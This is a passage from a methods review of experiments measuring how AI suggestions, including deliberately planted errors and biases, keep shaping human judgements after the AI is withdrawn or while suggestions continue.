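|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always assisted | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never assisted | – | – | – | – |
| Start at 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Start at 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Start at 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stop at 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stop at 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stop at 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

At the third decision, the people who start at 3 are using the AI for the first time, and those who stop at 3 have just lost it. Those who will stop at 4 have had it on every decision so far, so they count with the always-assisted group, while those who will start at 4 have not yet had it and count with the never-assisted group. All four histories therefore occur at the third decision, and simple differences between their averages estimate the four effects without bias.

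This assumes that people do not react to assistance, or its removal, before it happens. Clinicians who know they will lose the AI next week might start practising without it. It also assumes that participants do not influence one another. Colleagues who discuss cases may pass on what they have picked up from the AI, so carry-over could appear in people who never saw a suggestion. Where this is likely, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole clusters or sites to the same schedule. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* more generally advises randomising at the level at which people affect each other.

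The main drawback is lower precision, because the design divides participants among so many schedules. Wang and Baiocchi derive the group sizes that minimise the total squared error of the four estimates in the worst case. For 100 clinicians and four decision points, these are about 18 in the never-assisted group, 15 in the always-assisted group, 39 spread over the three starting times and 28 over the three stopping times. By the fourth decision, only the 33 or so clinicians in the never-assisted and always-assisted groups contribute to the estimate of the global effect, whereas all 100 would in a trial with just those two groups.

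The estimate of what remains after withdrawal is even less precise. At the fourth decision, it compares 10 or 11 people who have just lost the AI with the 18 who never had it. If each person makes a single yes-or-no decision, the standard error is about 18 points, far too large to detect a skilling effect of −4 points. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take more than 8,000 clinicians. Pooling the estimates from several decision points would help, as would treating each point as a block of many cases.

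Wang and Baiocchi also used simulations to find out when the double wedge estimates the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation. The case-by-case design is biased, unlike the double wedge, but it makes more use of each participant, so its estimate can be closer to the truth in a small trial. In one set of simulations, people became more likely to follow the AI the more they saw of it. Where full exposure added 20 percentage points to that likelihood, the double wedge had the smaller typical error once the trial included about 175 decision-makers. The threshold was about 833 where full exposure added 10 points, and about 3,678 where it added 5. However, the case-by-case design offers no straightforward way to estimate the other three effects.

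An investigator studying only carry-over needs fewer schedules, because they only have to compare people who have stopped using the tool with people who never started. The full design is useful for learning how a tool's benefit during use relates to its effect afterward.

Few existing trials address either question. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once, but only 51 (19 per cent) examined whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or lasted after the assistance ended. An AI tool searched for the trials and read them first. Wang then checked the extracted data by hand and changed this classification for 36 trials, so the figure involves some judgement. Some of the 51 only tracked changes during use, so fewer may have tested whether the effect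 lasted afterwards.

The designs of the reviewed trials would often have made carry-over hard to detect. In 52 trials, researchers randomised individual decisions, usually so that the same person handled both assisted and unassisted cases. Another 65 used a crossover design, in which each person works under one condition and then the other. People who have the AI first carry its influence into their unassisted period, which is used as control data. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made a median of 28 decisions each.

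### How long afterwards

The skilling effect is the effect on the first decision after the AI is removed. Decision biasing would disappear by the second decision, while a raised value or a wrong rule could last much longer. Researchers who measure carry-over therefore have to state how long after the AI's removal they measured it.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues build the delay into their definition. They call what a person carries forward from a history of working with AI the residual human state. It can include competence, judgement, reliance on AI, awareness of one's own performance, bias and a sense of control. The effect of a history is the difference between the state it leaves and the state that another history would have left, after the same delay:

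residual effect at delay τ = X(history, τ) − X(comparison history, τ)

X is the aspect of the person under study and τ is the time since the interaction ended. Nobody can observe X directly, so a study has to use a behavioural measure. For carry-over, this could be agreement with hidden suggestions. The comparison history can also involve AI, such as the same AI with a different interface, but this would show only how much more carry-over one interface produces than the other.

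The researchers acknowledge that the underlying notation comes from earlier work on causal inference. The most useful consequence for studying carry-over is a simple piece of arithmetic. Between an early and a late measurement:

change in the effect = change in the exposed group − change in the comparison group

An effect can shrink because the exposed group returns to its old behaviour, because the comparison group moves towards the exposed group, or for both reasons. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues applied the framework to four existing studies. In one, an experiment on diagnostic learning, better scores may only reflect a greater readiness to answer "positive". Another followed people for two months, long enough to show both groups' behaviour changing.

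In *AI tutors vs. tenacious myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2026) recruited 375 adults who believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Participants rated 16 statements from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the experiment targeted the myth each person believed most strongly. One group discussed that myth for three rounds with an AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which presented evidence against it. A second group read a textbook-style passage on the subject, and a third talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Everyone rated the statements again immediately afterwards, after 10 days and after two months.

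This was open persuasion, with the AI giving reasons for a correct view, so the results say little about whether people absorb suggestions unawares. They do show how the choice of comparison affects a conclusion about persistence. These are the average ratings that Corbett and Tangen report for the people who completed every stage:

| Group | Before | Immediately after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
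| AI dialogue about the myth | 91.2 | 52.3 | 50.3 | 57.1 |
| Textbook passage | 92.7 | 62.2 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Unrelated AI dialogue | 89.1 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 75.4 |

Two months after the corrective dialogue, participants' belief had fallen by 34 points. But it had also fallen by almost 14 points among people who had only chatted about an unrelated subject, so the effect of the correction was about 20 points, not the 34 that a before-and-after comparison would suggest.

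The gap between these two groups also narrowed. In the reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, which used all 375 participants and adjusted for their initial beliefs, the gap was 36.6 points immediately after the dialogue and 20.8 points two months later. About 62 per cent of the narrowing came from the unrelated-dialogue group, whose belief in the myth fell by 9.8 points. The rest came from the corrected group, whose belief rose by 6.0 points.

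Some of the fall in the rating may be regression to the mean. The researchers had selected each person's highest rating, and an unusually high rating is likely to be followed by a lower one even if nothing has happened in between. Similarly, if a study of AI suggestions selected people whose initial agreement with the AI was unusually low, their agreement would probably rise even if nothing had happened in between.

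The 62 per cent is uncertain because some participants dropped out. By two months, 20 per cent of the unrelated-dialogue group had left, compared with 12 per cent of the corrected group and 8 per cent of the textbook group. If those who left the unrelated-dialogue group still believed the myth much more strongly than the statistical model predicted, that group's real fall was smaller than estimated. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues tested this by raising the predicted ratings by up to 30 points. The unrelated-dialogue group's share of the narrowing then fell as low as 39 per cent, but it stayed above half when they kept the predictions within the 0 to 100 scale. The gap narrowed in every version of the test.

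The effect of the AI dialogue shrank by more than 40 per cent in two months when measured against an unrelated conversation, but showed no detectable change when measured against a textbook. Corbett and Tangen reported that the AI's advantage over the textbook was no longer statistically significant at two months, and described the two groups as converging. The reanalysis found an advantage of 9.8 points at first and 8.2 at the end. The 95 per cent interval for the 1.6-point drop ran from −5.1 to 8.2, so there is no good evidence of convergence, though the interval is also compatible with the loss of most of the original advantage.

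The same can happen with carry-over. If the exposed group's agreement with the AI stays at 74 per cent while practice raises the control group's from 66 to 70, carry-over falls from 8 points to 4. This reduction is real, because by then the exposed group would have made some of the same choices without the AI. But the exposed group's agreement has not fallen, so reporting only the shrinking gap would give readers the impression that people recover from an AI's influence if left alone.

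## Taking the AI away and testing what remains

A withdrawal test compares people who have lost an AI with people who never had it, while everyone works alone. The full version has five steps:

1. Everyone learns the task and shows that they can do it without help.
2. The investigator assigns people at random to an exposed group or a control group.
3. The exposed group decides a series of cases with an AI's suggestions, which are mostly right but always wrong on one kind of case. The control group decides the same cases alone.
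4. The investigator switches the AI off and tells the exposed group so.
5. Both groups decide further cases alone. Some are of the kinds they have already met, including the kind the AI got wrong. Others are of a kind the AI never classified.

Because people are randomly assigned to see the suggestions or not, the groups should not differ systematically in anything else. The consistent mistake in the third step is a planted error, which lets researchers recognise copying afterwards.

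### Why plant an error

Researchers can run a withdrawal test without planting an error, but the result is hard to interpret. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), one group worked through 12 problems with an AI and another group worked alone. Both groups then tried three more problems without help. The group that had used the AI solved fewer of these and skipped more than the group that had worked alone. They may have lost practice or motivation, but we can't tell from their failures whether they had also adopted anything from the AI, because it had no characteristic mistake for them to repeat.

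The same study shows why participants should take a screening test before they get access to the AI. The researchers excluded anyone who could not solve basic fraction problems, but weak solvers in the AI group could pass by submitting the AI's answers. That group may therefore have kept more weak solvers, who would do badly once the AI was removed.

An AI's natural mistakes are poor markers of copying, because people often make the same ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of human forecasters with those of language models across categories of question. The two patterns correlated at 0.87 even before ChatGPT's release, when forecasters could not have picked up their errors from it. The researchers think the models inherited human biases from their training data. An investigator who found such a resemblance among people who had used an AI could easily mistake it for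 carry-over.

After ChatGPT's release, the correlation fell to −0.28, so the study provides no evidence that forecasters were absorbing the models' errors. But the mix of questions may have changed, and the study was observational, so nobody took an AI away.

A planted error should therefore be one that people rarely make by themselves. It should also push answers in a consistent direction, so that someone who has learned it from the AI will make different mistakes from someone who is merely careless. And the AI has to be right often enough that people keep paying attention to it.

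### The tissue-sample experiments

Vicente and Matute used such an error in their 2023 experiments. Participants looked at images of "tissue samples", each a grid of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells, and decided whether the patient had an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. Half the participants learned that a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. The other half learned the opposite rule, so a general readiness to answer "positive" could not explain the results. Before starting, everyone practised on 12 samples and had to classify at least five of the last six correctly.

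The simulated AI was a label above the image that read "positive" or "negative". It was right about every kind of sample except those with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light cells, which it always called positive although they were negative under the first rule. These 40/60 samples did not appear among the first ten cases, so that people would not distrust the AI from the start.

Experiment 1 measured only how much people followed the AI while it was helping them. Of 169 psychology students, about half saw the AI's labels on 60 samples and the rest worked without the AI. On the ten 40/60 samples, the assisted students made 2.21 errors on average, compared with 0.69 for the others.

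Experiment 2 began in the same way, with 199 people recruited online, but everyone then classified 25 more samples without the AI. In the first phase, the group exposed to the AI misclassified 35 per cent of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6 per cent in the control group. After the AI was removed, the figures were 18 and 5 per cent, so about half of the exposed group's excess errors remained.

Five of the 25 unaided samples were half dark and half light. They had no correct answer, and the AI had never classified one. On average, the exposed group put 2.91 of the five in the category that the AI had wrongly chosen for 40/60 samples, and the control group put 2.15 there. Without a control group, an investigator might have assumed that unexposed people would split these samples evenly, at 2.5 out of five, and so estimated the effect at 0.41 of a sample instead of 0.76.

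Two other explanations do not fit these results. No two samples were identical, so people were not remembering the AI's answer to a particular image. They had not simply become careless either. Careless people should get both 40/60 samples and their mirror images, 60/40 samples, wrong, but the exposed group misclassified only 2 per cent of the 60/40 samples after the AI was gone.

The average of 18 per cent hides large differences between people. Individual error rates in the exposed group had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points, compared with the roughly 17 expected if everyone had been equally likely to misclassify a 40/60 sample. Some people must have repeated the AI's error often, while others hardly did so.

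Experiment 3 tested whether practising without the AI first would protect people from its error. All 197 participants classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, but in different orders. Ten samples in each phase were 40/60.

| Order | 40/60 errors in first phase | 40/60 errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Practising first did not reduce people's errors while they were using the AI. People who had just classified these samples almost perfectly made as many errors with the AI as people who had started with it. The experiment doesn't show whether practice protects against carry-over, because the people who practised first never worked alone after using the AI.

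The people who started with the AI kept making nearly as many errors without it. They also classified the half-and-half samples in the AI's direction an average of 3.72 times out of five, compared with 2.65 among people who had not yet seen the AI. But they worked alone at the end of the session and the other group did so at the beginning, so some of the gap could come from fatigue. In Experiment 2, however, the control group's errors did not increase as the session went on.

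### What people had learned

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have needed time to take back control of a task they had been leaving to the AI, or they may have learned a new way of classifying samples from it. If they were only readjusting, their errors should have declined as they worked alone, but in Experiment 3 the researchers found no significant decline from the first five unaided 40/60 samples to the next five. Results from the half-and-half samples also support the learning explanation, because the AI had given people no answer for those samples that they could repeat.

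They may have learned only to use a lower threshold. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the planted error is equivalent to a shifted threshold. The correct rule is to call a sample positive if more than 50 per cent of its cells are dark. Someone who lowered that threshold to 35 per cent would give all the same answers as the AI, including the wrong ones. They would also call the half-and-half samples positive, so those answers need not reflect any additional learning.

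A lower threshold would also make people more accurate on some cases. A sample with 60 per cent dark cells is close to a threshold of 50, where a small misjudgement leads to a wrong answer, but far above a threshold of 35. Fewer errors on 60/40 samples could therefore be a side effect of the bias rather than newly gained skill.

An investigator could avoid this ambiguity by linking the planted error to something other than the proportion of dark cells, such as the graininess of the image. No single threshold on cell colour could then reproduce the AI's answers.

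### Repeating the experiment

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) repeated the withdrawal test with 86 medical students. The students showed more carry-over than the participants in Experiment 2, although they might be expected to take a diagnostic task more seriously and rely less on the AI.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, moved the planted error to the 60/40 samples in two of their three experiments. One of those two included people who never saw the AI's suggestions. The change was useful because the AI had until then always mistaken mostly light samples for mostly dark ones, and people might naturally have done the same. The table compares the three experiments in which a control group worked alone throughout.

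| Experiment | People compared | Planted-error samples misclassified with AI on (exposed / control) | Misclassified after withdrawal (exposed / control) | Half-and-half samples classified in AI's direction (exposed / control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Experiment 2 | 199 | 35% / 6% | 18% / 5% | 58% / 43% |
| 2025, medical students | 86 | 35% / 1% | 26% / 1% | 76% / 39% |
| 2026, Experiment 3 | 162 | 35% / 4% | 24% / 6% | Higher in exposed group |

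Carry-over on the planted-error samples was 13, 25 and 18 percentage points. After the AI was taken away, people still made 45 to 74 per cent as many excess errors as they had made with it on.

A flaw in the 2026 comparison is that the control group had read a warning about AI errors and the exposed group in the table had not. The warning probably made little difference to the control group, who never saw a suggestion. Among participants who had read the warning, the gap after the AI was withdrawn was smaller, at 15 against 6 per cent, and not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

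The 2025 analysis treats every answer as independent, although each student gave many answers and tended to be consistent, a problem Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also note. In the worst case, each student would have answered every sample of one kind the same way, so each group of 43 students would have supplied only 43 independent answers. Even then, the gaps on the 40/60 and half-and-half samples would be more than three times their standard errors.

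A smaller finding from the same study is less secure. After the AI was taken away, students who had seen its suggestions made almost no errors on the remaining samples, while the control group made errors on 2 per cent of them. Vicente and colleagues interpret this as a modest gain in skill. But in the worst case, the gap would be smaller than its standard error. A shift in the students' decision threshold could also produce it without any gain in skill.

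These experiments make it likely that the effect is real in this task. They are not independent confirmation, because Vicente and Matute worked on all of them and the task was almost the same each time.

### How far the tissue-sample results extend

Simulating the AI gave the researchers exact control over its errors, but it also made those errors unusually easy to learn, because the AI was wrong about every sample of one kind and right about all the others. A real system's mistakes are usually more scattered. People may follow scattered mistakes just as readily while the system is on, without learning a pattern they could repeat later.

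The easy task rules out ignorance as the reason people copied the AI, because they knew the rule, had practised it and could apply it almost perfectly alone. Harder tasks could increase carry-over by making people depend more on the AI, or reduce it by making the AI's errors harder to recognise as a pattern. Keith Dreyer of the American College of Radiology's Data Science Institute told Scientific American that the premise of the 2023 study "is not consistent with medical imaging". Another outside expert called the study's design almost flawless as psychology.

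The time scale is the most serious limitation. In the 2026 experiment with a control group, the whole session lasted about 13 minutes, so the unaided phase came within minutes of the AI's last suggestion. The results cannot show whether people would repeat the error the next day. Vicente and colleagues recommend that future studies leave a longer gap before the final test.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) tracked unaided performance for longer. In sessions spread over four weeks, people judged possible misinformation with an AI chatbot and then judged new items alone. Their accuracy on the unaided items fell steadily. This suggests that using an AI can go along with a lasting decline in performance, but without a planted error the study can't show that people were copying the chatbot. A long-term test of carry-over would need repeated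 sessions and a planted error that people would not otherwise make.

### Bias that grows while the AI is present

Vicente and colleagues cite Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* as further evidence that people take on an AI's bias. That paper reports experiments with 1,401 people, but most of its main results come from people who were still using the AI.

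In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it exaggerated the bias, classifying 65 per cent of new sets as sad.

Another 50 people judged 150 sets alone, then 300 with the network. On each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. They changed it in 33 per cent of the cases where the two answers differed, which is immediate following. Their first answers also shifted, from 49.9 per cent "more sad" before they worked with the network to 61.4 per cent in the last of six blocks with it.

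People gave each first answer before they saw the network's response to that set, so they could not have been copying it. The network had influenced their judgement of new cases. However, they had seen its answer to the previous set only moments earlier, and the experiment ended while the network was still on. The experiment therefore does not show whether the bias would have lasted after the AI was removed.

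Glickman and Sharot also tested whether people learn a bias more readily from an AI than from other people. They varied both whose answers participants saw and what they told participants about the source, with 50 people in each condition.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" answers in first block | "More sad" answers in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
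| AI | Another person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| Other people | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| Other people | Other people | 51.5% on average, with no significant trend | |

Believing that their partner was an AI made people's bias grow faster, whether or not the belief was true. But the partners in the first and last rows were not equally biased. The human partners had called only about 55 per cent of sets sad, against 65 per cent for the network, so there was less bias to learn from them. People who believed that these human answers came from an AI ended at 54.6 per cent, about as biased as the answers they had seen. The experiment shows that this network influenced people more than these human partners did, but not that an AI would influence them more than an equally biased person.

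The last row is still a useful check on the others. Its participants did the same number of trials in the same format without becoming more biased, so fatigue or repetition alone is unlikely to explain the rise in the first row.

In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, first alone and then with three algorithms in turn. One algorithm was always accurate, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one was noisy but not biased. Again, people gave their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's.

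With the biased algorithm, the 120 participants overestimated by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 points when they worked alone. This increase was less than a tenth of the algorithm's own bias. In a follow-up with 50 people and five blocks instead of one, participants' bias rose by 5 points on average and grew from block to block.

The accurate algorithm had the opposite effect. People's average error was 15.0 points alone, 13.5 with the accurate algorithm, and 14.4 with the noisy one. Since practice was similar in both conditions, the difference suggests that people learned something useful from the correct answers.

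The order in which people used the algorithms provides a weak test of whether the bias lasted. In two of the three orders, people used the noisy algorithm immediately after the biased one, so a lasting bias should have appeared in the noisy block. The average overestimate there was 1.2 points, not significantly different from the 0.6 points when people worked alone. This counts against a strong lasting effect, but the noisy algorithm's answers may have corrected people's estimates, and a third of the participants had not yet used the biased algorithm.

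*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* likewise compares people's baseline judgements with those they made while receiving biased recommendations. The recommendations strongly influenced their judgements, and the researchers reproduced this effect in a larger sample, but the comparison doesn't measure how much influence remains after the recommendations stop.

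### Judgements after seeing AI-generated images

Glickman and Sharot's third main experiment did include a test after exposure. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, to generate pictures of financial managers. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures, well above their share of the profession in the countries for which the researchers had figures.

In each of 100 trials, participants saw photographs of six people of different races and genders and chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Fifty participants then viewed the AI-generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while 50 others viewed abstract patterns called fractals. Both groups then repeated the original task.

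The share of choices that went to White men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent in the exposed group and fell from 28.4 to 27.3 per cent in the control group. The exposed group's share rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the control group's (p = 0.02). The researchers found the same effect in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

This is evidence that an AI's output can affect choices people make after they stop using it. But the pictures did not suggest which of the six people to choose, so the experiment tests something broader than carry-over. Participants knew that an AI had made the pictures and may have consciously taken them as information about the profession. The task had no definite correct answer, so it did not contain a planted error in the strict sense. The final test came right after the pictures, and Glickman and Sharot say that further research is needed to find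 out how long such effects last.

### No detectable carry-over in rental bids

One withdrawal test found a clear influence during use and none afterwards. In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023), Wang, Liang and Yin asked people to act as travel agents and bid for rooms in New York. Each listing showed the host's race along with 20 other features. A bid succeeded if it was at least as high as the price the host had in mind. Participants earned more the further a successful bid was below the client's budget, so they had to predict the host's price to do well.

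The experiment had five groups. The control group never had an AI. For their first ten listings, the other four groups saw price predictions from a model with either low or high racial bias, with or without colours showing how each feature affected the prediction. Everyone then bid on ten more listings without AI. The analysis included 459 people.

To measure unfairness, Wang and colleagues expressed each bid as a share of the client's budget and subtracted the average for White hosts from the average for Black hosts. While the AI was on, the median difference was −0.004 with the low-bias model and −0.082 with the high-bias model. A typical user of the high-bias model therefore offered Black hosts about 8 per cent of the budget less than White hosts. On a pair of listings almost identical except for the host's race, the difference was about 3 per cent. The colours made people's bids less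 fair, although one might have expected them to expose the model's bias.

After the AI was gone, the researchers found no significant difference in fairness between any of the five groups. They suggest that people could not tell whether the model's patterns were worth learning, because they received no feedback during the task, and that ten listings may have been too few to learn from.

The medical students received no feedback either and still repeated the AI's errors, so the lack of feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Limited exposure is more plausible, since each participant saw only five listings from Black hosts with the AI, whereas the medical students saw ten planted errors among 60 samples. The pattern was also harder to detect because it affected a price that depended on many features, rather than a yes-or-no answer that depended on one.

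People may also have noticed the pattern and rejected it. Someone who accepts an AI's lower price for a Black host may be unwilling to apply the same discount on their own. People have no comparable moral reason to resist a wrong label on a tissue sample.

The model's bias also differed from a typical planted error because it reflected a real price gap in the data behind the experiment. For comparable listings, Black hosts charged an average of about $135 and White hosts about $162. A lower prediction for a Black host's listing could therefore be accurate as well as unfair, and measuring fairness alone would not show whether people had learned to predict prices as the model did. The experiment could also have missed a small carry-over effect, since each group had only about 90 people.

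The bidding and tissue-sample experiments differ in so many ways that finding carry-over in only one of them isn't a contradiction. Repeating the bidding task with 60 assisted listings, or the tissue-sample task with only ten assisted samples, would show how much of the difference in results is due to the amount of exposure.

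## Detecting delayed influence while suggestions continue

A withdrawal test requires switching the AI off, which a hospital or company that depends on it may be unwilling to do. An investigator can also look for delayed influence while the suggestions continue, by asking the person to make a first choice before seeing each suggestion and a final choice afterwards. Switching to the suggested option is immediate following. If first choices gradually move towards what the AI suggested on earlier turns, the influence is delayed, because the person has not yet seen the current suggestion.

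Psychologists call this three-stage procedure the judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) also uses it to record people's confidence before and after the advice, which can reveal an influence too weak to change an answer.

The switch rate should be calculated only over turns on which the person's first choice differs from the AI's, because only then can the person switch to the AI's choice. If someone disagrees with the AI on 20 of 100 first choices and then switches on 5, they have switched on 25 per cent of the turns where they could, but on only 5 per cent of all turns. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own choice.

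### The slot-machine experiment

Pandya and colleagues used this procedure in a slot-machine game. Each of the six machines gave between 0 and 4 points per pull, with fixed odds. Each of the 52 participants played one game alone and one with each of four algorithms, in varying order. Each game allowed only 30 pulls, so testing other machines left fewer pulls for the best one found so far.

The algorithms handled this trade-off differently. Two "greedy" ones picked the machine with the highest average payout so far, except on a fixed share of turns when they picked at random. Another, called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), gave each machine a score:

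score = average payout so far + √(2 ln n / m)

Here n is the number of the current pull and m is how many times the player has tried that machine. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is larger for machines the player has rarely tried. The fourth algorithm, horizon-aware UCB (HA-UCB), multiplied this bonus by a factor that fell steadily from 1 on the first pull to 0 on the last.

Suppose that by pull 20, one machine has averaged 2.5 points over ten tries and another 2.0 points over two. UCB scores them 3.27 and 3.73, so it picks the second machine. By then HA-UCB has cut the bonus to about a third of UCB's, which gives scores of 2.77 and 2.60, so it picks the first.

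In the table, "points lost" means how many fewer points players earned than they would have by always playing the best machine. The last two columns show how many pulls players took, on average, to choose a machine that the algorithm suggested, or would have suggested if it had been on.

| Algorithm | How it picks | Points lost when playing by itself | Pulls taken without suggestions | Pulls taken with suggestions |
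|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1-greedy | Best average, but random 10% of the time | 36 | About 2.5 | About 2.5 |
| 0.9-greedy | Best average, but random 90% of the time | 40 | 5 to 6 | Slightly fewer |
| UCB | Average plus bonus for uncertainty | 23 | 5 to 6 | Slightly fewer |
| HA-UCB | The same, with a shrinking bonus | 22 | 5.4 | Under 2 |

People playing alone lost 23 points. UCB and HA-UCB performed almost equally well by themselves, but people lost about six points fewer with HA-UCB's suggestions than with UCB's. People immediately following suggestions could hardly explain this difference, because they switched to a suggestion only about once a game with any of the algorithms.

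Pandya and colleagues therefore measured implicit influence, the delayed effect, separately from explicit influence, the switching. It is how much sooner players choose the algorithm's machines than they would have done anyway:

implicit influence = compatibility − delay

Compatibility is the number of pulls people playing alone take to choose what the algorithm would have suggested. Delay is the number they take when they can see its suggestions. Implicit influence is the difference between the two. It was more than 3.4 pulls for HA-UCB (5.4 minus a value under 2) and about zero for 0.1-greedy.

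Players may have considered 0.1-greedy's suggestions even though its figure was zero. It usually suggested the machine with the best average, which many people would have chosen next anyway, so its suggestions could do less to speed them up. HA-UCB's suggestions could do more, because unassisted players took 5.4 pulls to reach its choices, only slightly fewer than the average of six for someone picking at random.

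Delay runs until the player pulls the machine, so it includes the occasional immediate switch. In a second analysis, the researchers scored first choices separately, using HA-UCB's formula to rate how good each one was given the payouts so far. The scores differed from those of people playing alone, which is better evidence than the delay that the suggestions had changed how players approached the next turn.

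### Switches and first choices can diverge

The 4 per cent figure for explicit influence is ambiguous. Pandya and colleagues equate it with about one decision in 30, which implies a share of all turns, but they also describe it as a share of disagreements. If players disagreed with the algorithm on half the turns, one switch per game would be 3 per cent of all turns and 7 per cent of disagreements.

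Even 7 per cent is low compared with Glickman and Sharot's experiment on sad and happy faces, in which people changed their answer in 33 per cent of disagreements with the AI. They changed it on only 4 per cent of trials when they had no partner, and on 0.3 per cent when the AI agreed with them, so most of the 33 per cent was a response to the AI.

In Glickman and Sharot's four conditions, how often people immediately followed suggestions was also a poor guide to delayed influence. The last column shows how much more often, on average, people's first answers were "more sad" while they worked with a partner than when they had worked alone.

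| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Other people | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Other people | Other people | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People changed their answers in response to human answers labelled "AI" almost twice as often as to AI answers labelled "human". Yet their first answers shifted less, probably because the human answers were less biased. Someone can accept many corrections without becoming biased if the corrections don't consistently point in the same direction. A company that monitored only how often its staff changed their first answers could therefore miss a shift in the first answers themselves.

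### Suggestions change which payouts people see

In the slot-machine game, a suggestion can affect later choices simply by leading someone to a good machine. Suppose HA-UCB highlights a machine that a player has never tried. She tries it, wins 4 points and names it first on the next turn. HA-UCB bases its suggestions on the same payouts, so its next suggestion matches her first choice. But she would have made the same choice if she had first tried the machine by accident.

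This still counts as carry-over, because she would not have tried the machine without the suggestion, but she learned from the payout. Value shaping, by contrast, would make the machine more attractive even if she never played it. The difference matters when the AI is wrong, because people will leave a bad machine after bad payouts, but a preference created by the suggestion itself could last longer.

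If good payouts were the whole explanation, UCB should have had nearly as much influence as HA-UCB, since it did almost as well by itself. However, UCB kept suggesting uncertain machines until the end, so its later suggestions may have paid less. The experiment can't show whether this explains UCB's weaker influence.

Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, which used a game with ten boxes. If one box clearly pays more than the rest, a player and an algorithm will both choose it even if neither influences the other. They therefore used a model of how people learn from payouts to estimate each player's tendency to follow advice separately from the preferences that payouts would create. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the accuracy of the learning model. Glickman and Sharot's task avoids the problem because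 judging a face produces no payout that could attract people to one answer.

### A baseline from a different game

To calculate compatibility, Pandya and colleagues ran each algorithm on the games that people had played alone and recorded its suggestions, which the players never saw. An algorithm's suggestions depend on which machines the player has tried and how much each one paid out. After a few pulls, the assisted and unassisted games have different histories, so the algorithm suggests different machines in each. Some of the gap between 5.4 and 2 pulls could therefore exist because the suggestions were easier to reach, rather than because players had become more willing to choose them.

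The comparison also used the same people playing alone and with algorithms. If each type of game came first equally often, four in five players had played with at least one algorithm before playing alone. Any carry-over from those games would hide part of the effect.

All 587 people in Bao and colleagues' analysis first played three games alone, each with 70 choices. One group, the controls, then played three more games alone, while the others played three more with one of three algorithms. The researchers measured exploration by counting how often players switched from one box to another. Switching here does not mean changing a choice after seeing advice.

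| Group | Switches per game, first phase | Switches per game, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm in either phase | 32.0 | 22.3 |
| Algorithm that explored little | 33.1 | 14.6 |
| Algorithm that explored a lot | 34.3 | 26.0 |

The control group, which received no advice, made about ten fewer switches in the second phase than in the first. Compared with this group, people whose algorithm recommended more exploration explored slightly more, though the difference was not significant. A before-and-after comparison without the control group would suggest that the algorithm had made them explore less. Participants saw each recommendation before they chose, so these figures combine immediate and delayed influence.

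The experiment also bears on why some algorithms influence people more than others. Pandya and colleagues proposed that people do best with an algorithm that explores as they do. They sorted players by hand into 21 who explored early and then settled on one or two machines, and 31 who kept exploring throughout. In the first group, 57 per cent got their highest score with HA-UCB, compared with only 16 per cent in the second. Bao and colleagues found that similarity did not make people more willing to follow an algorithm's advice. People were more willing to follow one that explored less than they did, perhaps because they saw its consistency as a sign of expertise. These results are compatible, since how well people score with an algorithm is a separate question from how willing they are to follow it.

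### Asking for a first choice can change the final one

People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to abandon it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image, and the other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

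When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start reported that finding 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who answered before seeing it. With so few participants, the difference is uncertain (one-sided p = 0.07). Those who answered first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the assessment, and changed about 5 per cent of the answers on which they had disagreed with the AI.

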